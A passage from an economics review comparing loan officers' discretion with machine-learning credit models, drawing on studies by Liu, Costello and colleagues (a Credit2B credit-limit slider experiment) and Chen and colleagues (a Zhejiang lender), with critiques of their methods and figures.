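| B | 120% | 40,000 | 48,000 | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 132,000 |

Swapping the two loans raises profit from zero to 12,000, but only if each borrower repays the same share of the new loan as they did of the old one.

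For every borrower, Liu's equations adjust repayment by the same amount per yuan added to or taken from the loan, and Liu points out that these adjustments cancel out across the portfolio. Applying them to total repayments in yuan would therefore produce no gain. The gain must come from applying each borrower's repayment rate to the new loan size, as in the table.

Liu has some evidence that larger loans did not cause more defaults. The lender assigned applications to officers at random, so borrowers with generous officers got larger loans for reasons unrelated to their own risk. From this, Liu estimates that an extra 10,000 yuan raised the share repaid by 5 to 6 percentage points, perhaps because the money helped the business. Liu treats this as an upper bound, since generous officers may also have been better at refusing bad applicants. A simple regression gives an increase of 0.1 to 0.5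 points.

Both estimates are positive, which supports the reallocation. But they are averages across borrowers, so they don't show that a particular borrower could have handled twice the debt. If the upper estimate were right, the lender's bigger mistake would have been lending too little to almost everyone.

### What the model would have earned

Liu also trained a separate model for each officer to predict the size of the officer's loans from the hard information. This gives an estimate of how the officers would have done without soft information. The table shows profit on the test loans as a percentage of the amount lent.

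| How loan sizes were set | Profit |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on hard information | 13.5% |
| Officers, estimated without soft information | 14.0% |
| Officers' actual decisions | 15.6% |
| Boosted trees on hard information | 21.5% |

The boosted trees outperform the officers by 5.9 percentage points, a relative improvement of 38%. On an average loan, that is about 3,200 yuan, or $470. Liu reports similar results with other machine-learning methods.

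The model was also much better at ranking borrowers. The tenth of test loans it rated safest earned 28%, and the tenth it rated riskiest lost 16%. To see how the officers ranked the same borrowers, Liu compared the size of each loan with what the borrower had requested. Loans to the tenth of borrowers whom officers treated most generously earned 17%, and loans to the tenth they treated least generously earned 15%.

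The 16% loss is the most convincing result because it comes from loans the officers made, at the sizes they chose, so it requires no assumption about how borrowers would have handled a different amount. If these loans made up a tenth of the money lent, refusing them would have raised the overall profit rate from 15.6% to about 19%.

With a random test sample, the model can be trained on loans made after the ones it is tested on. Liu therefore retrained the model each month on earlier loans only, and it began to beat the officers in the sixth month. It also beat them when Liu trained it separately on each officer's own loans. But most of these loans ran for at least a year, so by the sixth month the lender couldn't have known how most of the first five months' loans would end. Unless the training data included only the payments received by then, the model was still using information the lender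 didn't yet have.

### How the officers misjudged hard information

Liu first asks how many facts the officers used. The file contained 205 variables after categories such as industry were split into separate yes-or-no variables. The repayment model used 147 of them, whereas the models of individual officers each used between 25 and 56.

The officers also seem to have weighed these facts by adding up good and bad points. A linear equation accounts for 83% to 92% of the variation in the officers' predicted decisions, compared with 66% for the repayment model. An officer might know that education and industry both matter but miss that education matters more in some industries than in others. This would explain why the officers did about as well as a linear regression when Liu removed their soft information.

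The difference in sample size may exaggerate the contrast. The repayment model was fitted to about 27,000 loans, and each officer's model to about 1,000 on average. Models fitted to less data detect fewer weak relationships and fewer combinations, so an officer may have used more facts than Liu could find.

The officers' other error was to overreact to alarming figures. Liu calls a borrower's information salient if at least one accounting variable is in the worst 5% across all borrowers, for example after a sharp fall in cash flow. Defaulters were more likely to have such a figure (28.1%, compared with 15.8% of other borrowers), but the officers gave such figures too much weight and ranked these borrowers lower than the model did.

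Officers' rankings differed from the model's by more than one tenth of the scale for about 80% of borrowers with salient information and 72% of the others. They differed by more than five tenths for about 32% and 19%, respectively. These rates are converted from Liu's probit regression. Liu describes officers as 28% more likely to misrank a borrower with salient information, but the 28% is a coefficient from that regression and can't be read as a percentage.

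Salient information had a larger effect on officers who had processed more than the median number of applications (3,793) than on less experienced officers. Liu does not settle on a reason.

### What soft information was worth

Liu measures soft information as the difference between the amount an officer lent and the amount that a model of that officer predicted from the file. If an officer would normally lend 50,000 yuan to an applicant with similar records but lent 65,000, the extra 15,000 presumably reflects something in the photographs or a phone call. It could equally reflect the officer's mood, so Liu tests whether the difference predicts how the loan turned out.

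The measure is weakly related to profit. Moving from its 25th to its 75th percentile is associated with a profit rate about 1.5 percentage points higher, but the measure alone explains only 0.3% of the variation in profit between loans. In the earlier table, soft information raises the officers' profit from 14.0% to 15.6%. Liu considers this a minimum, partly because an officer who routinely calls about a certain kind of figure will appear to be responding to the figure itself rather than to what the calls reveal.

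The alarming figures that officers overreacted to also prompted them to investigate. They spent 77 minutes on borrowers with salient information, compared with 68 on others, and their decisions about these borrowers departed further from what the file predicted. Liu explains this with a small model in which an accounting figure x measures a borrower's quality with some noise, and the officer doesn't know how noisy it is. If quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise has variance v, the best estimate of quality is x / (1 + v). A phone call at cost C reveals v, and is worth making if

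x² × Var(1 / (1 + v)) > C.

For example, if v is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the officer should multiply the figure by either 1/2 or 1/4, and the variance of that weight is 1/64. A call is then worth 1/64 for a figure of −1 and 9/64 for a figure of −3. So it makes sense for the officer to ask about the sudden drop in cash flow and not about the ordinary accounts.

Liu counts a large disagreement with the model as an officer's mistake. But disagreements were most common among the borrowers whom officers had investigated most, so some may reflect what the officers learned rather than overreaction.

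### A model trained on the best officers' loans

Liu tried to combine officers with the model by dividing officers into three groups, based on how well their soft information predicted repayment, and training a separate model on each group's loans. The idea is that soft information is correlated with facts in the file, so a model trained on skilled officers' loans can pick up some of what they knew. This method does not let anyone adjust the model's decisions.

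The model trained on the most skilled group's loans earned 22.0%, compared with 20.1% and 18.9% for the models trained on the other two groups' loans and 21.5% for the model trained on everyone's loans. The improvement over that last model is small, at half a percentage point, and Liu gives no margin of error for it. The three training groups add up to 33,879 loans, which is the entire sample, including the test loans. Either the table counts loans before Liu removed the test set, or Liu tested the models on loans used to train them.

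Soft information causes a further problem if officers use it to refuse applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have a sudden fall in cash flow. A skilled officer calls them all, refuses the 60 who can't explain it and lends to the other 40, who repay normally. A model trained on those loans learns that a fall in cash flow is harmless. It will look accurate in testing, because the test loans have also passed the officer's check. If the lender then stops making the calls, the model will treat all 100 such applicants as good borrowers.

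### Why Wang and Liu disagree

Neither researcher names the lender, but they almost certainly studied different companies.

| | Wang | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Households and small businesses | Small businesses |
| Period | 2010–2013 | 2011–2015 |
| Annual interest rate | 48% on the typical loan | 24–25% |
| Average loan | Just over $5,000 | About $8,000 |
| Lender's own credit rating | Yes | No |
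| Loans used to test the model | The same loans used to estimate it | Loans held back from training |
| Result | Officers earned $35 more per loan | Model earned 5.9 points more profit |

Different ways of counting fees might account for some of the gap in interest rates, but they can't explain why Wang's data include loans from 2010 when Liu's lender started in 2011, or why only one lender had an internal rating.

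The strength of the model probably explains much of the disagreement. In Liu's data, the officers beat a linear regression by 2.1 percentage points and lost to boosted trees by 5.9. With only the linear regression, Liu would have concluded, like Wang, that the officers did better. If Wang's algorithm was similarly rigid, a more flexible one might have reversed his result, even without the benefit of hindsight.

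Soft information has value in both studies. Liu estimates that value at 1.6 percentage points, or about $130 on an average loan, which is more than the $35 by which Wang's officers beat his algorithm. But Liu's model gained 7.5 points over the officers by using hard information better, nearly five times what the officers gained from soft information.

Wang describes his study as comparing officers who used credit scoring with credit scoring alone, whereas Liu's officers had to weigh dozens of facts without a score. Wang's study therefore comes closer to testing whether discretion improves on a model, and its result favours discretion. In *Can Loan Officers Outperform Computers*, an opinion piece for American Banker, Wang recommends using officers together with automated models. Liu's results don't contradict that advice, because Liu never tested officers who could see the boosted trees' predictions.

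### Applicants whom the models never faced

Both studies judge the models only on applicants whose loans officers had already approved. Liu's lender received about 32,000 applications a year and approved 14,000. A model that replaced the officers would also have to assess the other 18,000, and nobody knows how well they would have repaid because the lender never gave them loans (the problem of selective labels). The officers may have used their phone calls mainly to catch applicants who were lying, in which case both comparisons miss much of the officers' value. They may also have refused many good borrowers whom a model would have identified. The data can't distinguish these possibilities, so Liu's suggestion that replacing the officers would substantially raise profits goes beyond the evidence.

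The reallocation also assumes that borrowers would accept the model's offers. But 14% of approved applicants turned the loan down, and Liu estimates that cutting an offer from 60,000 to 27,000 yuan raises the chance of refusal by 11.7 percentage points. The assumption probably doesn't overstate the model's performance much, because the smaller offers would go to the borrowers with the highest predicted risk, whose refusals would hurt the lender least.

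A bigger concern is that applicants might change what they report. Much of the household information in Liu's data came from the applicants, and some of it, such as how long they had lived at their address, was hard to verify. This information predicted repayment when an officer might call to ask about it. It could become less reliable if applicants learned which answers led to a larger loan and that nobody would check.

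The US car lender used its automated system on real applicants and raised profit by 10.2% relative to the underwriters, compared with 38% in Liu's calculation. The lenders and decisions differ too much to attribute the whole gap to testing on past files, but only the car lender's figure includes the effects of whom the system approved and which customers accepted its terms.

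## An experiment that let suppliers adjust a model's credit limits

Unlike the studies so far, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested what happens when a lender has a model's recommendation and may change it. The lenders were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. A random half received a new control for moving the model's credit limits up or down. Over the next two months, their customers improved more in paying on time and in credit scores than the other companies' customers did. The gain came mainly from customers that were private firms with little public presence. Among customers with many suppliers, punctuality got worse.

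### Suppliers as lenders

Trade credit is a seller's agreement to deliver goods to a business now and take payment later. A manufacturer that delivers $20,000 of coats to a shop and asks for payment in 30 days has lent the shop $20,000. Costello and colleagues cite an estimate by the Bank for International Settlements that trade credit supports two-thirds of global trade.

A common explanation for why a coat manufacturer would give shops credit, described in *In kind finance* (Burkhart, 2004), is that suppliers learn about borrowers in the course of business and so can monitor them better than banks can. A supplier sees at once when a shop's orders shrink, and its staff may visit the shop. Its credit manager, who does the job of a loan officer, can therefore pick up much more soft information than the car lender's underwriters could.

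The loans in the experiment had no interest rate and no covenants, and the time allowed for payment rarely varied within an industry. A supplier could adjust only the amount. This makes overrides simpler to study than in car lending, where price and approval change together. But suppliers couldn't charge risky customers more, and their reward for lending was the profit on the goods.

### The score and the recommended limit

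The companies all belonged to Credit2B, a credit information network that the payments company Billtrust bought in 2018. Members must upload a monthly record of what every customer owes them and how late each balance is. Credit2B adds credit bureau data, financial filings and alerts about events such as bankruptcies. A neural network, a model that learns from past cases how to combine many inputs, then predicts whether each customer will pay on time and gives the prediction as a score from 0 to 100. In a later version, according to Billtrust (2020), a score of 80 means an 80% probability of paying on time.

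To recommend a credit limit, Credit2B first uses the volume of trade to calculate the most a supplier could tolerate being owed by a customer with a perfect score. It then reduces this amount according to the customer's actual score. If the maximum were $50,000 and the reduction were proportional, a customer with a score of 80 would get a limit of $40,000.

All of a customer's suppliers see the same score. If one of them knows that the customer is about to lose its biggest contract, the score won't reflect this until it shows up in the data. In a survey before the experiment, members rated the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average. One wrote that the limits were excellent for well-established companies but too low for certain clients they had come to know. Only 14% of members replied, so the survey is weak evidence of how common this view was.

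### The slider

On 30 November 2018, the companies in the treatment group got a slider on each customer's page. It started at the model's limit and ran from "conservative" to "aggressive". Credit managers received instructions by email, webinar and banner to move it if they had private information about a customer. The control group saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

The slider's main effect was probably on paperwork, since it gave managers no new information about their customers. Many of the companies required a Credit2B report before approving a month's credit, and some let managers depart from the report's limit only slightly, or only with a superior's permission. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report itself, so managers could follow their own judgment and still have a matching report on file.

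Billtrust's *Predict and prevent credit risk with Agentic Credit Lines* describes a tool in which AI agents recommend increases and cuts to credit limits, but credit managers still review and make every change.

### How the managers used it

Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers inferred how suppliers had used it from the gap between what a customer owed and the limit the model had recommended. If the recommended limit was $40,000, a debt of either $60,000 or $20,000 counted as a 50% departure from the model.

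They then made a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group with the slider. For example, the average departure might rise from 51% to 72% among companies with the slider, and from 51% to 54% in the control group. The control group's 3-point rise shows what would have happened without the slider, perhaps because of Christmas orders, so the slider's estimated effect is the remaining 18 points.

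Costello and colleagues found an effect of 18 percentage points on departures. They call it an 18% larger increase, but departures averaged about 51% beforehand, so the relative increase is more than a third. When they compared suppliers of the same customer in the same month, the effect was 13 points.

The slider had no detectable effect on the total amount of credit, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of about 30% in either direction. Departures above the recommended limit grew by about 49 percentage points, and departures below it by 8. If the total stayed the same, managers must have made many small cuts and fewer large increases. For example, if every limit were $100,000, offsetting one increase of $49,000 would take about six cuts of $8,000.

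This pattern is less certain than the overall effect. Lending can't fall below zero but can exceed a limit by any amount, which makes increases look larger. The growth in cuts also disappears in comparisons between suppliers of the same customer in the same month. And a customer who owes less than the limit may simply have bought less. Random assignment should balance such differences in demand between the two groups, but an individual low balance still isn't evidence that a manager made a cut.

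The direction of the shift is clearer. Before the experiment, more than half of the treatment group's credit was with customers who scored above 80. Once managers had the slider, they on balance moved some of that credit to lower-scoring customers, whom the model rated as riskier.

### Payment and credit scores

To measure performance, the researchers fixed each customer's share of a supplier's lending at its December 2018 level and followed the same customers through January and February. If the managers had used good information, the customers they favoured in December should have improved more than the model predicted.

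The main outcome is the share of a balance that was on schedule in one month and late in the next. This share fell by 13 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. The researchers call this a 13% larger reduction, but this figure too appears to be in percentage points. As a check, they compared credit scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose scores do not draw on Credit2B's lending data. The average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 2.8 points more in the treatment group.

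The table shows the slider's estimated effect for different kinds of customer. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Customers | Departures from the model (points) | Late payment (points) | Experian score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +13.1 | −13.0 | +2.8 |
| Publicly traded | +20.9* | −1.3* | +0.4* |
| Private | +12.9 | −16.2 | +3.2 |
| Private, no social media accounts | +19.4 | −17.8 | +3.9 |
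| Private, with social media accounts | +7.3* | −4.5* | +1.0* |
| Few suppliers | +12.0* | −5.1* | +0.5* |
| Many suppliers | +16.7* | +24.9* | −0.8* |

### Private firms without social media accounts

The improvement came from private firms that had no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. With private firms that were on social media, managers with the slider did no better than the control group. Those firms made up about nine-tenths of the private-firm observations in the analysis of departures, so the extra discretion made no detectable difference to payment for most private customers. Economists call borrowers opaque when outsiders can find little information about them. They have usually treated all private firms as opaque, because private firms don't have to publish accounts, and expected them to benefit from a lender who knows them.

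The researchers suggest that credit models can now use unconventional public data that only a person would once have noticed. They don't show that this model used social media data, and a non-disclosure agreement prevents Costello from describing its inputs. Firms with no social media accounts may also have less information in credit bureaus and public filings. Under either explanation, the result suggests that a lender should allow more discretion where its model has little data. Billtrust now publishes a separate score for the quality and timeliness of the data behind each prediction, which a lender could use to decide where to allow discretion.

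There is some evidence that the managers used soft information. Suppliers had recorded a comment about the customer in the previous year for 17.9% of loans with large departures from the model, compared with 6.2% of those with small ones. In one comment, a supplier noted a rumour that a firm had lost its largest customer. Another contained an email from a customer's employee, who promised that the firm would pay eventually and mentioned that he was often asked to delay cashing his own pay cheque. A manager could take that email as a reason to extend credit or to cut it, which helps explain why two people with the same soft information may override the model in opposite directions.

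Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that soft information explains the results. If managers were using what they had learned over years of dealing with a customer, they should have changed the limits of long-standing customers most. Instead, departures from the model's limits grew by 23 points for newer customers and 9 points for long-standing ones. Departures also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones, but the estimate for public companies comes from only 1,661 observations and is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

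Costello and colleagues respond to the point about new customers by arguing that suppliers investigate most carefully at the start of a relationship, when the model has few transactions to learn from. This is plausible, but the managers made much larger adjustments for newer customers without getting a visibly better result. Late payment fell by 12 points among newer customers and 15 points among older ones, a difference that is not statistically significant.

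Sutherland's other explanation is that the slider reminded managers of discretion they already had. As *Technology is changing lending* points out, the control group could also depart from the model, and departures averaged more than 50% before the experiment began. A reminder might matter most for new customers and public companies, where managers would not otherwise have thought to override the model.

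The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and does not show how suppliers would have done if they had followed the model exactly. If managers in both groups were already acting on their most important private information, the comparison would leave out the gains from doing so. It would measure only the value of the additional overrides made with the slider, which could be much smaller or larger than the average value of the overrides managers already made.

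### Customers with many suppliers

Late payment rose among customers with an above-median number of suppliers. The researchers use this number to measure competition, reasoning that a supplier with many rivals may offer generous credit to win an order. Total sales orders also rose more in the treatment group. The researchers report the difference as 68%, but this is a difference in logarithms and corresponds to an increase of about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 270%.

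Their explanation is that managers knowingly accepted slower payment in return for sales. The model predicts only whether a customer will pay on time, but a supplier also cares about what the customer buys.

A seller or lender breaks even at a default rate of g / (g + L), where g is its gain if the customer pays and L is its loss if the customer defaults. Suppose a supplier sells goods for $10,000 that cost $7,000 to make. It gains $3,000 if the customer pays and loses $7,000 if the customer never does, so it breaks even at a default rate of 30%. A bank that lends $10,000 for a month at 1% interest gains $100 if the loan is repaid and loses $10,000 if it isn't, so it breaks even at about 1%, ignoring funding costs and recoveries. At a default rate of 10%, the bank would lose an average of $910 per loan, while the supplier would still make an average of $2,000 per sale.

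Late payment costs the supplier even less, about $44 if the customer pays 20 days late and the supplier borrows at 8% a year. Judging a seller's credit decisions only by how often its customers pay late can therefore make profitable overrides look like mistakes.

However, this calculation holds only for sales the supplier would not otherwise have made. If a customer would have bought the same goods with a lower limit, the higher limit adds no profit and exposes the supplier to a larger loss. The experiment did not measure profit, and the order data cover each supplier as a whole, so the extra orders may have come from customers other than those given higher limits.

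Orders nearly doubled while total credit stayed about the same, which is also strange because suppliers in this network sell on credit. Perhaps suppliers had not delivered the goods before the data ended, since the order figures rely partly on customers' projections. If so, the payments for those goods also fell outside the study, and it can't show whether the additional sales were profitable.

The evidence of harm is also weak. The 25-point increase in late payment is significant only at the 10% level. Credit quality fell by a statistically significant 1.2 points on Credit2B's own score, but the change in Experian's score was not significant. The researchers preferred Experian's score because the lending itself may have caused part of the fall in Credit2B's. However, loans to these customers became 0.2 percentage points more likely to go to a collection agency, an increase that is significant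 at the 5% level.

The results by number of suppliers are also hard to reconcile with the overall result. Late payment fell by 13 points overall, but by only 5 points among customers with few suppliers, and it rose among those with many. The researchers estimated these effects separately, so they need not average exactly to the overall figure. Still, one would not expect late payment to fall by more overall than it did in either group, which makes it hard to trust the size of any of the three estimates.

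Managers may also have overridden the model for commercial reasons unrelated to rivals. In *The Lender's Lender*, Freeman finds that US public companies offer less generous trade credit to customers who account for more of their sales, partly because of pressure from the companies' own lenders. A manager who cuts a limit for this reason may not doubt the customer's creditworthiness.

### Two months of outcomes

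The researchers use "default" for any balance that was current one month and 1 to 30 days late the next. About 40% of the suppliers' customers were already behind on a payment when the experiment began, so late payment was common. The study ended too soon for the researchers to observe many payments 90 days overdue, the usual mark of a bad account.

Referrals to collection agencies, a more serious outcome, fell by 0.6 percentage points more in the treatment group. But the suppliers' average collection rate at the start was only about 0.5%. If the two measures are comparable, the slider would have had to eliminate almost all collections within two months, which seems unlikely.

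The shift towards customers with lower scores may explain part of the apparent improvement. Low scores tend to rise and high scores tend to fall, because an unusually bad or good month is often followed by a more normal one. Suppose customers who score 30 gain an average of 5 points over two months, while those who score 90 lose 1. If a supplier has 20% of its credit in the low group and the rest in the high group, its average score will rise by 0.2 points. If another supplier has 40% in the low group, its average will rise by 1.4 points. The second supplier would appear to have chosen customers who were about to improve, even if it had picked them at random from those with low scores.

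The same could happen with late payment if the managers moved credit to customers who had just had a bad month. The effect might also be strongest among opaque firms, whose scores may change more erratically because they are based on less data. This effect would not explain why payment got worse among customers with many suppliers. The researchers could test for it by comparing customers who had the same score and payment record in December. The study shows that the treatment group's customers improved more than the control group's, but not that they ended up safer.

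The researchers did not register in advance which types of customer they would compare, but they argue that established theories guided their choices. They also had an algorithm search for the groups in which the slider led to the largest departures from the model. It picked out private firms with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers. This supports the claim about where managers used the slider, but it doesn't show whether they were right to use it there. The search did not look for better payment, and one of the group's traits is associated with gains from discretion while another is associated with losses. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later measured loan profits at a lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation.

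Costello sits on the advisory board of Credit2B-Billtrust, and the researchers helped to design and promote the feature they were testing. The paper discloses her position, and the experiment could hardly have been run without the company's cooperation. Some of the results are unfavorable to the slider, including worse payment among some customers. The company keeps both the model and the formula for the slider's range confidential, so outside researchers can't easily check how either affected the managers' choices.

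## A Chinese lender whose officers have the final say over a model's recommendation

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang province, a credit model recommends whether to approve each application and on what terms, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared the recommendations with the decisions for 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. In the April 2026 version of their paper, the officers' decisions earned an average of 1,044 yuan (about $145) more per loan than the model's recommendations would have. In the December 2025 draft, they earned 223 yuan less. Both versions use the same loans, but the result changed sign because the researchers changed one assumption about the interest rate on loans that the model would have refused.

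Unlike the slider experiment, this study has no control group. The officers' profits come from the company's records, but the model's are always calculated.

### From officers to a model and back

The company opened in December 2015. From 2016 to 2020, its officers made every decision, using financial data and what they could learn about an applicant's reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, a model decided every application without them. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say.

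It did this partly because Chinese regulators had capped interest rates. The company could no longer charge risky applicants enough to cover their risk, so the model rejected them, in such numbers that the company struggled to grow. A cap lowers the break-even default rate, g / (g + L). Suppose a default costs the company 60 yuan for every 100 it lends. If it gains 20 on a repaid loan, it breaks even when 20 / 80 = 25% of borrowers default. If a cap reduces the gain to 12, it breaks even at 12 / 72, or about 17%. Applicants with a default risk between 17% and 25% then become unprofitable.

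Officers can't undo this effect. They can help only by finding refused applicants who are safer than the model predicts, and the company hoped to reach customers for whom soft information matters more. But it also wanted to make more loans, and officers can approve more loans without knowing anything the model doesn't.

The limits have since tightened. Caixin's *China Caps Borrowing Costs Charged by Micro-Loan Companies* (2026) reports a ceiling of 24% a year on the total cost of such loans, due to fall to about 12% by the end of 2027. The officers in this study charged an average of 14.5%, so if the rule covers their employer, their typical loan will exceed the lower ceiling.

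### What the officers knew

A customer officer, whose job is to bring in applicants, helps each one complete the application. The model combines this with data from the central bank's credit registry, commercial vendors, records of the applicant's spending and any past loans from the company, more than 20,000 variables in all. Its methods include gradient boosting, which Liu used to outperform another Chinese lender's officers. It then produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, gives a loan amount, interest rate and term. This lets the researchers compare the model with the officers on every loan.

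The company assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer reads the report, meets online with the applicant and the customer officer for about 30 minutes, then decides and files a written explanation. An approved applicant gets a line of credit and draws on it four times on average.

These officers therefore had both a strong model's output and a conversation with the borrower. The American car-loan underwriters had neither, and Liu's officers had no model.

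### Larger credit lines at lower rates

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Annual interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |
| Profit as a share of the credit line | 9.5% | 8.1% |

The model had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans in the sample, so the officers made most of the loans against its recommendation. In at least a quarter of cases, the officer approved at least five times the amount the model recommended, and in at least another quarter, the officer cut that amount by at least 10%. The officers' credit lines also varied only about half as much as the model's, so the officers treated borrowers more alike than the model would have.

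Officers don't always use such freedom so heavily. At a Chinese lender that makes loans against cars, officers made only modest adjustments to the algorithm's decisions, which stood unless an officer overrode them (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*). At the Zhejiang lender, by contrast, an officer has to interview every applicant and make a decision, so departing from the model takes little extra effort.

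The last row of the table divides average profit by the average credit line. The officers earned more in total but less per yuan of credit, and the additional 34,899 yuan they offered brought in only 1,044 yuan of profit, or 3%. The extra lending was worthwhile if the company had money to spare. If it had a fixed sum to lend, the same 161,846 yuan would have earned about 15,400 yuan at the model's profit rate, roughly 2,300 more than the officers earned.

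These percentages are not returns on money lent, because borrowers don't draw their lines in full. The difference between them comes largely from the interest rates, since the researchers assume that a borrower would have repaid equally well on either set of terms.

The officers' decisions raised profit on about 57% of loans and lowered it on about 43%. The profit figures leave out the officers' pay. The sample has about 770 loans per officer, so a gain of 1,044 yuan per loan is about 800,000 yuan ($110,000) per officer, probably far more than an officer costs. But by the December draft's estimate, each officer lost the company about 170,000 yuan before pay.

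### How the researchers calculated the model's profit

Chen and colleagues calculate the profit from an officer's decision using the borrower's actual payments, as in the car-loan experiment. To estimate the profit from the model's recommendation, they assume the borrower would have drawn the same share of the credit line, repaid the principal on the same dates and paid the model's interest rate. They measure the officer's contribution as the difference between the two profits, divided by the amount the borrower actually drew.

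Let r₁ be the profit per yuan at the officer's interest rate and r₂ the profit per yuan at the model's, and let k be the model's credit line divided by the officer's. The officer's contribution is then

r₁ − k × r₂.

In the paper's example, the model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 in January 2024, finished repaying in December and earned the company 5,933 yuan. The calculation assumes that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 under the model, because its line was half as large, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount drawn, is counted as the officer's contribution.

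But the borrower drew 100,000 yuan, exactly the amount the model recommended lending. If the borrower had drawn the same amount on the model's terms, the company would have earned 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost it 1,049 yuan.

Officers can also score badly without making a bad loan. Suppose the model recommends 300,000 yuan, the officer approves 100,000, and the borrower repays in full. If the lender would earn 10% on either amount, the officer's contribution is 10% − 3 × 10% = −20%, even if the officer had good reasons for caution. Differences in the size of the credit line account for 37% of the variation in officers' contributions, and adding the interest rate, the term and whether the model recommended refusal raises this only to 42%. Since most borrowers repaid, the measure largely favors officers who approve larger credit lines.

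The calculation doesn't use the model's shorter terms. Chen and colleagues defend using actual repayment dates by arguing that the company's collection department sets the schedule independently.

### Loans the model would have refused

The change of sign comes from the approving overrides. If the company had followed the model, it would not have made these loans, so the model's side of the comparison has no obvious interest rate. The December draft used the rate the model had attached to its refusal, which was often very high. The April version assumes the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. This reduces the average rate on the model's side from 18.15% to 16.39% and its average profit from 13,377 yuan to 12,109. The officers' profit is 13,153 yuan in both versions.

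The April assumption is more sensible, because nobody would have paid the model's price for a loan it refused, but the calculation still uses the refused applicant's repayment record and the model's suggested loan amount. Suppose the model recommends refusal, with a suggested amount of 30,000 yuan, but the officer lends 150,000 and earns 8%, or 12,000 yuan. Lending to other borrowers would have earned 9%.

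| What happens to the money after a refusal | Profit from following the model | Officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The company lends 30,000 to others | 2,700 | +9,300 |
| The company lends all 150,000 to others | 13,500 | −1,500 |
| The company finds no other borrower | 0 | +12,000 |

The first row resembles the researchers' method, although a lender that refuses a loan of 150,000 yuan has 150,000 to lend elsewhere. The company brought officers back because the model was leaving it with too few borrowers, so the last row may be closest to its position. In that case, the whole profit on an approving override counts in the officer's favour. If these loans, 61 in every 100, earned even 5,000 yuan each, they would bring in 305,000 yuan, about three times the 104,000 that the April estimate implies for all 100. According to the December draft, the overrides were less profitable than loans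 that both the model and the officer approved, but a lender with spare money needs to know only whether they made a profit.

### What the officers wrote down

Chen and colleagues also ask when officers add the most value. The answer depends less on the average being right, though it still uses the same measure. Their twelve indicators cover soft information, agency problems and what they call behavioural bias.

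The table shows how each of the twelve is related to the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount drawn. All twelve are in the same regression. An effect of 0.36 points is worth 360 yuan on 100,000 yuan drawn. The second column leaves out borrowers who were late by ten days or more. The third assumes that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model, up to the model's limit. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

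| Indicator | Main estimate | Without late borrowers | Same amount drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long note from the officer | +0.29 | +0.19* | +0.17* |
| Note on business prospects | +0.18* | +0.18* | +0.10* |
| Note on family support | +0.36 | +0.33* | +0.13* |
| Note explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.34 | +0.33* | +0.18 |
| Referral | +0.16* | +0.09* | +0.14* |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.17 | −1.09 | −0.89 |
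| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.56 | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| Officer behind colleagues | −0.64 | −0.68 | −0.41 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.44 | −1.46 | −0.57 |
| Officer asked for data the model had used | −0.20* | −0.21* | −0.12* |
| Busy hour | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.10* |
| Near a national holiday | −0.34 | −0.33* | −0.02* |

The researchers treat the first five indicators as evidence of soft information. Liu had to infer such information from officers' decisions, but here the officers wrote it down. One noted that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another explained that a client's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. A third wrote that an applicant was involved in a court case as the plaintiff, a detail that a model that counts lawsuits could easily miss.

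In the December draft, notes explaining lawsuits added 1.07 points when the model had recommended refusal but only 0.16 when it had recommended approval. One would expect this difference if the officers were correcting a specific error, such as a refusal based on a harmless lawsuit.

But an officer who wants to lend five times the model's amount has more to justify than one who agrees with it, and so probably writes a longer note. If the borrower repays, the larger loan also scores well on the researchers' measure. Long notes could therefore be correlated with high contributions even if they contained no useful information. In the third column, where the borrower draws the same amount either way, the benefit of a long note is smaller and no longer statistically significant, which supports this suspicion. The explanations of lawsuits and cash flow are the only soft-information indicator that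 remains significant at the 5% level.

Another reason referrals are ambiguous is that they include applicants recommended by the officers' acquaintances, so the indicator may reflect favours as well as information about a borrower's character.

### Personal ties and pressure to keep up

The officers contributed less when the borrower came from their own province. A shared background could help an officer judge an applicant, so the researchers interpret the negative result as favouritism. Random assignment strengthens this interpretation, because officers could not choose to handle applications from people they knew. In the December draft, the effect was −1.62 points when the model had recommended refusal and a statistically insignificant −0.49 when it had recommended approval. Favouritism would probably do most damage in the first case, where officers could approve applicants against the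 model's recommendation.

Still, a province can have tens of millions of people, and most officers and borrowers who share one are strangers. The effect also disappears in another test, which compares the logarithm of actual profit across loans with the same calculated profit under the model.

Customer officers have their own reasons to want a loan approved, so the company expects its loan officers to judge how reliable each customer officer is. This is harder when the customer officer works in a remote area, and the loan officers contributed 0.56 points less in these cases. Chen and colleagues treat this as an agency problem, but it may equally be that the loan officers lack soft information about the customer officer.

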